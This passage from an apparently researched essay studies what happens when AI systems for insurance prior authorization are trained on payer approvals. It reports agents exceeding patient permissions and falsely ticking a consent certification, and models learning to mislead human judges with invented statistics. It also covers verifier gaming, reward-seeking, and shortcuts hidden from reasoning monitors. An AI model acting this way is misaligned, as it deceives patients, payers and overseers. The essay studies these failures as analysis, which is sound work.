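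The best recent evidence on distortion comes from *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), which tests AI agents working on the patient's side. Its 47 simulated cases are based on real ones in which an advocate helped a patient get something, such as a walker, from insurers, clinics and suppliers. The agent has to find out who is responsible, get the patient's permission where necessary and get the right forms to the right people. Software checks each action as the agent takes it, so the agent's grade doesn't depend only on how the case ends.

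Fourteen models attempted every case three times, for 1,974 runs. The agents achieved everything the patient needed in 921 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 (28%) of those. In 164 runs the agent lacked a permission it needed, in 126 it acted or wrote something without evidence, and in 88 it did something the case expressly prohibited. Some runs fall into more than one group.

In one case, a man wanted a mobility scooter through Ohio Medicaid. The agent, Claude Opus 5, asked whether it could contact his primary care office and sign a consent form for that office, and he agreed. The form had a box certifying that the patient had reviewed when the consent would end and how he could revoke it. The agent ticked the box without asking him. Later it booked a wheelchair clinic appointment that he hadn't authorized and told the clinic that his signed consent covered the visit. In all 16 runs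 that got this patient everything he needed, the agent made a false statement on the same consent form.

When Vasudevan and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same case, the run that broke a rule was six steps longer on average, so the agents don't seem to have broken rules to save work. Ignorance of the rules wasn't the main problem either. Agents opened the guide to consent in 76% of runs, and 29% of those runs still included a permission failure, compared with 39% of the others. Among successful runs, 45% of those on hard cases included a violation, compared with 11% of those on light cases.

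*BABA-Bench* tests finished models, but its results show what training on outcomes would reinforce. If a developer had given one point to every run that got the patient what was needed, 28% of the points would have gone to runs that broke a rule. Choosing a model by results alone can also reward rule-breaking. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but each succeeded without breaking a rule in 52.5%. The benchmark's insurers are simulated, and it has no human baseline, so human advocates might break the same rules.

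### Persuading without better evidence

A system can also learn to manipulate the reader without changing the facts. In the knee case, the letter mentions that the woman stopped exercising after two weeks, but in the middle of a long, fluent paragraph about her pain, after a confident statement that a scan is the natural next step. A reviewer with three minutes for the file misses that detail.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the classic experiment on this, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small models, now very old by the field's standards, on approval, or at least on a prediction of it. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

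People are too slow to score every answer during training, so the researchers used stand-ins for human judgment. For the reading task, they trained a second model to predict what people would approve. One version learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two replies. In a pilot study for the programming task, people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers gave one point for passing the two simplest tests available and zero otherwise.

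The researchers then paid people to judge the models' work from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten student programmers had ten minutes for each program. The researchers paid them more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong work approved, before training | Wrong work approved, after training |
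|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely changed in correctness, but they became better at defending wrong answers with consistent arguments and plausible invented statistics. Their programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but the student accepted only the trained model's program.

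Laziness among the student judges is hard to blame for these results, because they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average against 540) and still made more mistakes. Reinforcement learning in general is also hard to blame. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of predicted approval, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

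An insurance reviewer who leans toward refusing may be harder to persuade than these judges were, and may also learn to distrust fluent letters, including true ones.

Persuasion and distortion can change the totals in the running example of 1,000 requests, of which 700 are warranted and 300 are not. At the start, the payer approved 560 warranted requests and 60 unwarranted ones. Suppose the hospital's system now rewords every request, and the payer approves 630 warranted and 240 unwarranted ones. The approval rate rises from 62% to 87%, but the number of correct decisions falls from 800 (560 approvals and 240 refusals) to 690 (630 approvals and 60 refusals). The accepted-error share, q, rises from 9.7% to 27.6%.

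The hospital can reply that 70 more patients now get care that the payer had been wrongly refusing, and that a count of correct decisions treats a wrongful denial as no worse than an accepted error. The rewording added 180 accepted errors and removed 70 wrongful denials, so it's an improvement if a wrongful denial is more than about 2.6 times as bad as an accepted error. That could easily be true of a cheap, safe scan for a patient who might have cancer, but it's much harder to believe of spinal surgery. The hospital sees only the 250 extra approvals, so it can't tell whether the rewording helped. The number of errors among them depends on whether the payer could be persuaded to approve more of the unjustified requests or more of the justified ones.

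### Withholding requests

The hospital can also raise its approval rate by not sending requests that are likely to be denied. In the knee case, the system estimates a 30% chance of approval because the therapist's records are missing, and it advises the doctor against submitting the request.

Of the original 1,000 requests, the system might withhold 300 that the payer would have refused, 100 of them warranted and 200 unwarranted.

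| Invented example | All requests sent | 300 withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 1,000 | 700 |
| Approved | 620 | 620 |
| Denied | 380 | 80 |
| Approval rate | 62% | 88.6% |
| Warranted requests without approval | 140 | 140 |

This approval rate is even higher than the one from rewording, but nobody has gained treatment. Some patients may have lost it, because they can't appeal if no request was submitted. At the appeal and success rates that KFF reported for Medicare Advantage in 2024, about nine of the 100 patients whose warranted requests were withheld would have got their care through appeal.

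Holding back only the 200 unwarranted requests would have saved everyone time without depriving any patient of anything the rules allowed. But the approval rate would then have been 77.5%, so a manager who judges the system by that rate will prefer the version that also drops the 100 warranted requests.

Whether a system learns this depends on small details of the reward. If it earns one point per approval and nothing for a denial, withholding gains it nothing, since it gets 620 points either way. If each denial also costs c points, then a request with a probability a of approval is worth

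a − c(1 − a),

and this is positive only if a is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, the system should withhold anything with less than an even chance. With a penalty of a quarter of a point, the cutoff is 20%. Such a penalty would look quite reasonable to a hospital, because fighting denials takes staff time. An approval target gives the same incentive. An equipment supplier with the figures in the table could reach Medicare's 90% threshold for skipping prior authorization by withholding just 12 more of its doomed requests.

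An experiment like the one by Wen and colleagues can't detect this behavior, because the model has to answer every question it gets. The agents in *BABA-Bench* were free to stop, and in 71% of the runs that fell short, the agent closed the case itself with required work still open. Nobody had trained those agents to avoid denials, so they probably just failed to find the next step. But a developer who penalized denials would be starting with models that already give up early.

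### Copying the gatekeeper's preferences

The last behavior affects what the system requests. Suppose the insurer usually pays for steroid injections in painful knees and usually refuses scans. After enough training on those decisions, the system drafts a request for an injection. A busy doctor may sign it, although she would have ordered a scan if she had written the request herself. Everything in the draft is true and the insurer approves it, so no denial prompts anyone to reconsider the choice.

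Stanford Health Policy notes that insurers' own algorithms can lock in the flaws of past coverage decisions too. If insurers' and doctors' software both learn from the same decisions, the insurer's old habits will shape what doctors request as well as what reviewers allow.

A model can copy its judge's preferences in two ways. It may have learned a habit, such as requesting injections whenever it reads about knees, or it may have an internal representation of what the judge wants and use that representation when it writes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reserves the term "reward-seeking" for models with such a representation, and notes that a model can reliably earn high rewards without one. When the insurer starts covering scans, a model with the habit will keep requesting injections, while a reward-seeking model will switch as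 soon as it is told of the change.

### Changing the rule but not the patient

A hospital could therefore test its own system by checking whether the submission changes when the payer's rule changes but the patient does not. The tester gives the system the same chart twice, once with the real rule and once with an altered one that requires, say, four weeks of exercise instead of six. Because a language model's wording varies anyway, the tester repeats this several times under each rule. The tester compares the drafts' claims about the patient, the presentation of those claims and the requests. If the woman exercised for "about four weeks" in drafts written under the four-week rule and "about six weeks" in those written under the six-week rule, the system is distorting the evidence.

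| Behavior | What changes with the rule | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting requirements of form | Attachments, headings and order | That the records are genuine |
| Distorting the evidence | Facts about the patient | The chart, since a system might exaggerate under every rule |
| Persuading without better evidence | Emphasis and tone | Whether a reviewer with unlimited time would decide differently |
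| Withholding requests | Which requests the system sends | Whether the altered rule really excludes them |
| Copying preferences | The treatment requested, unless the habit is fixed | What an independent doctor would order |

The last column is necessary because some bad systems would pass the test and some good ones would appear to fail it. For example, a system that writes "six weeks" for every patient under every rule would pass because its answer never changes.

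The opposite problem arises with a true claim that passes only in stock wording. Suppose the payer's software accepts "failed conservative management" and rejects "did eight weeks of exercises with a therapist and is no better". A system that switches to the stock phrase has changed its submission because of the rule, but the woman's history is the same in both versions. The rule only affects wording here, so the tester has to compare the meaning of the drafts as well as their words. But the stock phrase is vague enough to cover a patient who quit after two weeks, so a second test keeps the rule and substitutes such a patient. If the system uses the phrase for that patient too, it has learned to use it to get approval regardless of whether the patient completed the treatment.

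An exaggeration that wins needed care is harder to judge. Suppose the woman exercised for five weeks, has clear signs of torn cartilage, and would get a scan from any sensible specialist. The system writes "six weeks" and the insurer pays. The test catches this because the same system would have written "five" under a four-week rule. The request was unwarranted as it stood, since the insurer requires six weeks, but the woman is better off.

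Although the crude rule would have harmed her, tolerating the exaggeration is risky because the system has learned to write "six", not to recognize when a patient needs a scan. It will do the same for a patient with a mildly sore knee. The false history may also reach the next doctor who reads her file. A system could serve her well without this risk by reporting five weeks, describing the signs of a tear and asking for an exception. If that fails, the fault lies with the rule, and testing the hospital's software can't fix it.

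An altered rule can also make different facts relevant. If the new rule covers locking of the knee, the system can reasonably mention locking only under that rule. But if it mentioned the knee's improvement in week five only when the rule made improvement harmless to the chance of approval, it would be withholding a relevant fact under the other rule. The tester therefore needs to list in advance the facts that a fair reviewer would want to know under either rule.

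### Two experiments that work like the test

Researchers have run tests much like both of these on language models, though not on claims. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles about toy trains. The model reads descriptions of several trains and has to write a rule that explains why some go east and others west, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple checker tries the rule on those same trains, but it also accepts an answer that just lists each train's direction, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". So the researchers renamed all the trains and checked the same answer again, because only a real rule still works after the renaming.

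On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 Nano gave 368 answers that passed the simple checker but failed after the renaming. GPT-5 Mini, set to think hard, gave 83, and the full GPT-5 gave four. Some of these answers had the form of a general rule but listed particular cars in their conditions. Models without reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, such as GPT-4o, gave none. Two Olmo 3 models with such training also gave none, so the training doesn't always produce this behavior. This part of the study tested finished models, and Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI had trained its models.

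They then trained two copies of a small Olmo model themselves, so this part is an experiment on training with an accept signal. The copies differed only in the checker that supplied the reward. With the simple checker, the model's scores before and after renaming rose together until about step 250 and then diverged. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. With the checker that renamed the trains, the gap stayed near zero. They trained only one model with each checker, on one type of puzzle, and neither checker had a stake in the result as an insurer would, so training on an insurer's decisions might have a different effect.

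Across all models, the harder half of the puzzle difficulty levels produced 458 shortcuts and the easier half produced 40. The rule violations in *BABA-Bench* followed the same pattern. If billing systems behave similarly, they will distort most in complicated cases, where honest evidence is hardest to assemble and hardest for a reviewer to check.

The experiment by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI is closer to changing the payer's rule. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned the two copies on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the model's grader rewards. They didn't just put these claims in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

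In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its work only by breaking the promise. A version from late in training broke it 87% of the time if it had read documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if the grader in them rewarded honesty. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The supervisor, the promise and the task were identical, so the difference came from the model's beliefs about the grader. The late version also broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it had read any documents.

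More training on graders' verdicts thus went along with more attention to what the grader would approve, at least in o3. This may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. It was one person's project during a training course, but the code and outputs are public. Helff and colleagues also found no shortcuts in the Olmo 3 models they tested, which is consistent with this result.

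A hospital's version would be easier to set up, since a billing system normally gets the payer's rules in its prompt or looks them up. But a capable model may notice that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a user and a grader as a test and sided with the user for that reason. Altered rules should therefore look like ordinary policy updates, and payers issue enough of these to use as templates.

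### Why reading the model's reasoning isn't enough

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a hospital might hope to search that reasoning for remarks such as "this payer never checks the dates" instead of running the test. It might even penalize such remarks in training. Google has published figures on what happened in one run where training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning.

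A passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually indicate reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grading process, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

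If shortcuts really rose by 26%, silent ones became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2), while openly admitted ones fell by only about 10%, far less than the 61% fall in the telltale terms. The model presumably used fewer of those terms for each shortcut it still admitted, or the 26% is only a rough guide. Either way, anyone counting the terms would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The model was trained on a grader's verdicts, though that grader had no money at stake. A hospital that penalized its system for writing "this payer never checks the dates" could likewise end up with letters whose dates are still wrong and reasoning that no longer mentions the dates.

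## Why approvals can rise while correctness falls

Suppose a hospital gives its applicant system one point for every request the insurer approves, and the approval rate climbs for months. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* works out when such a climb hides a fall in the amount of correct work. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), an automatic checker, or verifier, gives each answer one point or none. Here the verifier is the insurer, and a correct answer is a warranted request.

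The mathematics assumes a simpler payer than real hospitals face, one whose rules never change and that approves every warranted request. Its only mistakes are therefore approvals of unwarranted requests. An adversarial gatekeeper breaks both assumptions, and only some of the results still hold without them.

### Equal pay for right and wrong

With p as the approval rate and q as the accepted-error share, a submission is correct and approved with probability p(1 − q), and wrong and approved with probability pq. Either kind of approval earns one point and a refusal earns nothing, so the average reward is

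p(1 − q) + pq = p.

The q cancels, so in the running example a system with 310 accepted errors among its 620 approvals would get the same reward as one with 60, and nothing in the reward would push it back towards correct requests.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the same problem more generally. They hypothesize that a simple score fails to distinguish between behaviors that people would value very differently, and that strong training then favors the easiest of those behaviors.

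### The condition for falling correctness

Training changes p and q together. By the product rule, correct approvals change at the rate

(1 − q) · dp/dt − p · dq/dt.

The first part is what the system gains from extra approvals, and the second is what it loses as errors take up more of the approvals. Correctness therefore falls when

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt.

Suppose p is 0.6 and q is 0.3, and some further training raises p by 0.02.

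| Invented example | p | q | Correct approvals | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.420 | 0.180 |
| q rises by 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.403 | 0.217 |
| q rises by 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.428 | 0.192 |

The hospital sees a 62% approval rate in both of the last two rows, but correctness falls in one and rises in the other. Correctness stays the same if q rises by about 0.023. Accepted errors became more common even in the last row, where correctness rises, so a growing error share doesn't by itself mean that the system is getting worse.

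The paper proves its result for gradient flow, an idealized form of training in which the system's parameters move smoothly in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Approvals cannot fall under gradient flow, because dp/dt equals the squared length of the gradient, which is never negative. So whenever correctness is falling, approvals must be rising. A later version of the system will have more approvals and less correctness than an earlier one if and only if the inequality holds at some moment during training, though correctness may recover afterwards.

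### Hack bias and leakage

The inequality doesn't explain why q would grow in the first place. For that, the paper looks at how the system's parameters would have to change to make each kind of submission more likely. Let s_C be the average direction of change that favors correct submissions, s_E the one that favors accepted errors and s_R the one that favors refused submissions. If all three kinds occur, the error share grows exactly when

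(s_E − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q‖s_E − s_C‖² > 0.

The dot product measures agreement between two directions. It is positive if they point roughly the same way and negative if they oppose each other.

The term containing q is hack bias. Accepted errors earn reward, so they help steer training in proportion to their share of approvals. Hack bias is never negative, and it increases with q as long as the directions stay the same.

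The other term is correctness-to-hack leakage, which can have either sign. Suppose refused letters barely mention physical therapy, correct letters mention it, and the wrong letters that the payer approves discuss it at length. A system that learns to write less like the refused letters will mention therapy more, which favors the wrong letters over the correct ones, so leakage is positive in this case.

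Now suppose refused letters and accepted errors both give vague dates, while correct letters give exact ones. Moving away from the refused letters means giving exact dates, which favors the correct letters. Leakage is then negative, and q shrinks if leakage is negative enough to outweigh hack bias.

The proof covers the system only at one moment. The directions change as the system learns, so growth at that moment doesn't guarantee growth later.

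### A toy case with three responses

The paper illustrates one way that errors can gain ground with a policy that has only three possible responses to a single case. One is correct, one is wrong but accepted, and one is refused. Each has its own adjustable number θ, and a softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

probability of a response = e^θ / (the sum of e^θ over all three).

Write p_C and p_E for the probabilities of the correct response and the accepted error. Training for approval raises the correct response's θ at the rate p_C(1 − p) and the accepted error's θ at the rate p_E(1 − p). The logarithm of the ratio p_E/p_C therefore changes at the rate

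(1 − p)(p_E − p_C).

This is positive exactly when q exceeds one half, meaning that the accepted error is more common than the correct response. The more common approved response becomes even more common, because the system produces it more often and so receives more reward for it.

Correctness can rise before it falls, so a hospital that audits the system early may find it improving. Suppose the policy starts with 20% correct responses, 30% accepted errors and 50% refusals. Training first moves probability from refusals to both kinds of approved response, so correctness rises to about 28% by the time approvals reach roughly 85%. Few refusals then remain, and accepted errors grow mostly at the expense of correct responses. Correctness is back to around 20% once approvals pass 98%, and it then falls towards zero.

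In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found a similar winner-take-all pattern in a related model. When the reward is informative, training eventually puts all the probability on whichever correct answer was most likely at the start. A wrong answer that the payer always accepts is rewarded like a correct one, so it can end up with all the probability if it starts out as the most likely of the accepted answers.

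The three-response case is only an illustration. The threshold of one half comes from giving each response its own θ, and the paper doesn't claim that neural networks follow the same rule. In a real model, the same parameters affect many responses.

### Experiments with known answers

The researchers first tested the theory on contextual bandits, simple problems where a system sees a prompt, picks one response and gets a reward. They used eight prompts, each with 16 correct responses, 16 accepted errors and 16 refused responses. The system had only four adjustable weights, shared across all the responses, so making one response more likely also made similar ones more likely.

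The approval rate started at two thirds. In the main comparison, leakage started at −1 and hack bias at 4q, where q is the error share, so the error share would grow from the start only if it was already above 25%.

| Starting q | Hack bias | Leakage | Sum | Correctness as approvals rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | Rose |
| 30% | 1.2 | −1 | 0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | 2.0 | −1 | 1.0 | Fell throughout |

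The inequality for falling correctness explains the difference between the last two rows. With q at 50%, the initial loss from the changing mix is 0.037 per unit of training time and the gain from extra approvals is 0.031, so correctness falls immediately. With q at 30%, the loss is 0.006 and the gain is 0.035, so correctness initially rises.

In another comparison, the researchers kept the starting approval rate and error share fixed, with q at 30%, and changed only the refused responses. Correctness rose briefly and then fell when this made leakage +1, but rose together with approvals when it made leakage −3. So a hospital could measure its starting error share perfectly and still not know whether training would raise or lower correctness. The three patterns in the table also appeared when the researchers replaced the fixed features with a small neural network.

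They then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. Each prompt gave six digits to convert and a rule for replacing each 1 or 2 with a pair of digits, such as 1 → 12 and 2 → 21. The correct answer had 12 digits, but the checker tested only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint in which the last two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong, so the model could pass the check by copying the hint without solving the problem.

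The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the checker would reject. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on the checker's verdicts for 20 rounds, without audits.

| Test results, average of five runs | Accepted | Correct | Accepted-error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 56.2% |
| After 20 rounds | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.8% |

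All five runs moved in the same direction, and each used only 320 sampled answers. The result was even worse when the fine-tuning mixture contained fewer refused answers. Acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8%, while correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

This is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to gradient flow, because the model trained on random samples with a standard optimizer. It doesn't show how often the effect would occur in practice, because the researchers had planted the shortcut and taught the model to use it, and the model began with more accepted errors than correct answers.

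A model doesn't always need to see many examples of cheating before it starts to cheat. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which six models learned from worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

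### What approval records can't reveal

A hospital might hope to notice the problem in its own logs. The paper makes the generous assumption that these logs contain every prompt, submission and approval decision, along with the system's parameters and gradients throughout training. It proves three limits on what anyone can do with them.

The proofs compare different answer keys, each of which lists every possible submission as correct or wrong. Since this payer never refuses a correct request, all refused submissions must be listed as wrong in any key that could be true. Approved submissions can be listed as correct or wrong.

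Suppose that under one answer key every approved submission is correct, and under another some are wrong. Training uses the payer's decisions, not the key, so with the same random choices the system will write the same submissions, earn the same rewards and make the same updates under both keys. Because the logs will be identical, a monitor that reads only the logs will raise an alarm in both cases or in neither. Its chance of catching real errors therefore equals its chance of raising a false alarm.

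The hospital may already know that some approvals are wrong and want to find out which. If a key marks some approvals as correct and others as errors, reversing its verdict on every approved submission produces another key that also contains errors and fits the logs equally well. The monitor's guess about any particular approved request is right under one key and wrong under the other. Its chances of being wrong under the two keys add up to 1, so under at least one of them it does no better than a coin toss.

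If the hospital has only the logs, it can't reliably adjust the training to make accepted errors less likely without also making correct approvals less likely. Suppose the 620 approvals consist of a group of 560 and a group of 60, and one of the groups is the errors. The adjustment has to shrink only the group of 60 if those are the errors, and only the group of 560 if those are. The logs are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only the logs makes the same adjustment in both and fails in at least one.

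The reversed key is absurd, and a clinician who read a few of the requests would quickly see which group was which. The paper accepts this. Its limits rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible key, but a monitor may still do well if it has outside knowledge that connects what a request contains with whether it is correct.

Hospitals have plenty of such knowledge. Staff can compare a letter with the patient's chart and the coverage rule, and a language model that knows some medicine can attempt the same. But the evidence of correctness then comes from the comparison, which a longer record of approvals wouldn't improve.

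Developers often try to prevent reward hacking by penalizing a model for drifting from its original behavior. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For a given K, the probability of an accepted error can change by at most √(K/2). If K is 0.02, the limit is 0.10, so a system that started with 60 accepted errors per 1,000 requests could end up with as many as 160. The penalty limits the size of the change but not its direction, and it uses no information about correctness, so the limit on selective reduction also applies to it. Independent audits of some approvals do supply that information, and in the same paper they reversed the language model's decline.

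### Wrongful denials and changing rules

The assumption that payers never refuse a warranted request is plainly false, and an appendix to the paper works out what happens without it. The logs of approvals then miss some of the correct work, so the total becomes

all correct requests = approvals − accepted errors + wrongful denials.

In the running example, the hospital sends 620 − 60 + 140 = 700 warranted requests. Suppose the hospital also penalizes its system for denials, so the system withholds 100 of the 140 warranted requests that the payer would have refused. It also fixes the paperwork on another 20, which the payer now approves, and makes 10 fewer accepted errors. Approvals rise to 630 and accepted errors fall to 50, but the hospital now sends only 630 − 50 + 20 = 600 warranted requests.

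If the payer never wrongly denied a request, rising approvals and falling accepted errors would guarantee more correct requests. Wrongful denials remove that guarantee, because the system can improve both figures while giving up on patients whom the payer would have refused. The formula for the growth of the error share still holds, but only for approved requests. The three limits also still apply, since a payer that makes more kinds of mistakes leaves even more answer keys possible.

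The effect of wrongful denials on training depends heavily on whether they are random. Rad and colleagues studied a checker that makes random mistakes in both directions, like a clerk who misreads one file in five regardless of what it contains. Their measure of the checker's quality is

J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

The payer in the running example approves 80% of warranted requests and 20% of unwarranted ones, so J is 0.6. If b is the probability of a wrong answer, then in their model

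db/dt = −η(J/σ)b²(1 − b)²,

where η is the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. At J = 0 the system learns nothing. Random mistakes therefore slow the learning without changing where it ends up, as long as J stays above zero. Rad and colleagues saw the predicted reversal around J = 0 when they trained a model to write Python programs and flipped some of its rewards at random.

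Training on the decisions of a payer that misread files at random would thus be fairly safe, even with a 20% error rate. But payers' mistakes depend on what a request contains, so a system can learn to trigger some mistakes and avoid others. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of mistakes on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they could control exactly which mistakes the checker made.

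In one test, the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formatting symbol. The model stopped using the symbol and eventually did about as well as it would have with a perfect checker. In other tests, the checker accepted anything that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic. But Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, so for the problem above it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

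The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even if the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers, and that one pattern of mistakes did more damage than another with a higher error rate. In the bandit experiment, the initial error share alone also didn't determine the outcome.

Wrongful refusals had a relatively mild effect in these experiments, but that may not carry over to insurance. When the checker refused correct answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese, and the sum was still right. However, a system that requests knee injections instead of scans to avoid refusals would change the patient's care.

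The other unrealistic assumption is that the payer's rules stay the same. If the payer tightens them, approvals can fall even though the hospital's training is still pushing them up. A rule change might also give the hospital a little information about correctness that ordinary approvals don't contain, for instance if the payer demanded therapists' records because it had audited old claims and found false ones. Neither the growth formulas nor any theorem in the paper covers a payer that adapts.

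Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory of exploitable errors the largest gap in the field. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* provides part of such a theory, but only for gradient flow with a fixed checker. The experimental evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Hackable rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines when one reward is a safe substitute for another. Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. The definition doesn't require that training ever move from one policy to the other.

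Approval rate and correctness can be compared on three hypothetical systems. The first system's submissions are always correct and approved, the second's are always wrong and approved, and the payer always refuses the third's. Approval rate ties the first two systems and correctness ties the last two, so the two measures don't rank any pair in strictly opposite orders.

Another system could flip a coin between the correct submission and the refused one, so its approval and correctness rates would both be 50%. The system that always gets errors approved has a higher approval rate, 100%, but is never correct. Approval is therefore a hackable substitute for correctness once systems can behave randomly, as language models do.

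Skalse and colleagues proved that this is almost unavoidable. If every random mixture of actions is allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. But for any finite set of policies that behave differently, a reward always has an unhackable substitute that neither ranks them identically nor scores them all the same. Approval is such a substitute for the original three systems.

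The definition is so strict that a reward counts as hackable even if no training process would ever find the bad policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Unlike the definition, the inequality for falling correctness identifies when gradient flow actually passes through two such policies.

### Paying for what the evaluator can see

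The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a similar problem in 1991. They showed that when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, rewarding the measurable parts draws effort away from the rest. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this result to AI.

In their model, an AI divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work. Quality i is worth w_i to the developer. The evaluator observes only some of the qualities and rewards each of those at a rate r_i. The AI then acts as if the qualities had these weights:

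- λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i for a quality that the evaluator observes
- (1 − λ)w_i for a quality that it doesn't observe

Here λ is between 0 and 1 and measures how far the evaluation drives the AI's behavior, as opposed to the developer's real goals.

Suppose a hospital cares equally about good documentation and the right choice of treatment, and the payer rewards only documentation. Let both values of w be 1, the payer's r be 1 and λ be 0.5. The weights are then 1 for documentation and 0.5 for treatment. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, an even split of effort is best, but the AI puts 80% into documentation and 20% into treatment. The total value of its work is about 5% lower than with an even split.

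Wang and Huang prove that an AI of this kind always puts too little effort into the qualities that the evaluator can't observe. The result depends on their formula for the weights, which already gives the unobserved qualities less weight than they deserve, so they overstate it when they present it as following from a few axioms that nobody could reasonably deny. If the evaluator produced a single score that combined all the qualities in the right proportions, which the axioms allow but the formula rules out, the AI could maximize that score and divide its effort perfectly. Holmström and Milgrom had already reached the general conclusion, as Wang and Huang acknowledge.

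The model still describes payers reasonably well, since they judge paperwork and mostly don't see the patient. The distortion is smaller where two qualities tend to improve together. For example, a hospital that has to record dated therapy sessions may also get better at making sure patients attend them.

Another theorem covers AI agents that use tools, such as a records search or a payer's web portal. Wang and Huang assume that each pair of tools can interact in ways that need separate checking, so five tools create at least 15 qualities to check and 20 tools create at least 210. Evaluators who can check three qualities per tool would cover all 15 in the first case but only 60 of the 210, or 29%, in the second. The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the assumption about pairs, and one comparison of the finished letter with the chart could catch mistakes from many different interactions.

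Wang and Huang present their most alarming claims as conjectures. They suggest that an AI above some level of ability will start to spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate, and that beyond this point a more capable AI may leave the developer worse off. Their argument for the threshold is incomplete because they haven't shown in general that the benefit of this manipulation overtakes its drawbacks only once as ability increases. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that very capable agents cause catastrophes when they pursue almost any fixed goal defined by outcomes, but the proof relies on special conditions and on abilities far beyond those of a billing tool.

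The conjectured threshold would matter to a payer that relies on people to read requests. A hospital's system could attach 300 pages of genuine, accurate records to every request, so that no reviewer had time to find the page that counted against approval. The payer would then approve more requests because it could no longer check them properly.

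## How hospitals and insurers changed their coding when payment rules changed

Hospitals were learning from payers' decisions long before anyone trained a language model on those decisions. Economists have decades of evidence on what organizations do when their income depends on what they write down, gathered by comparing the codes hospitals reported before and after payers changed the prices of codes.

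Upcoding means reporting a diagnosis or service as more severe or complex than the facts support, which raises payment. Coding intensity is a broader term for how much severity appears in the records of a given set of patients. It can rise because of upcoding, fuller records or sicker patients. Economists often use "upcoding" for any rise that sicker patients can't explain, so their estimates usually include some accurate codes that used to be left out.

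### A price change unrelated to patients

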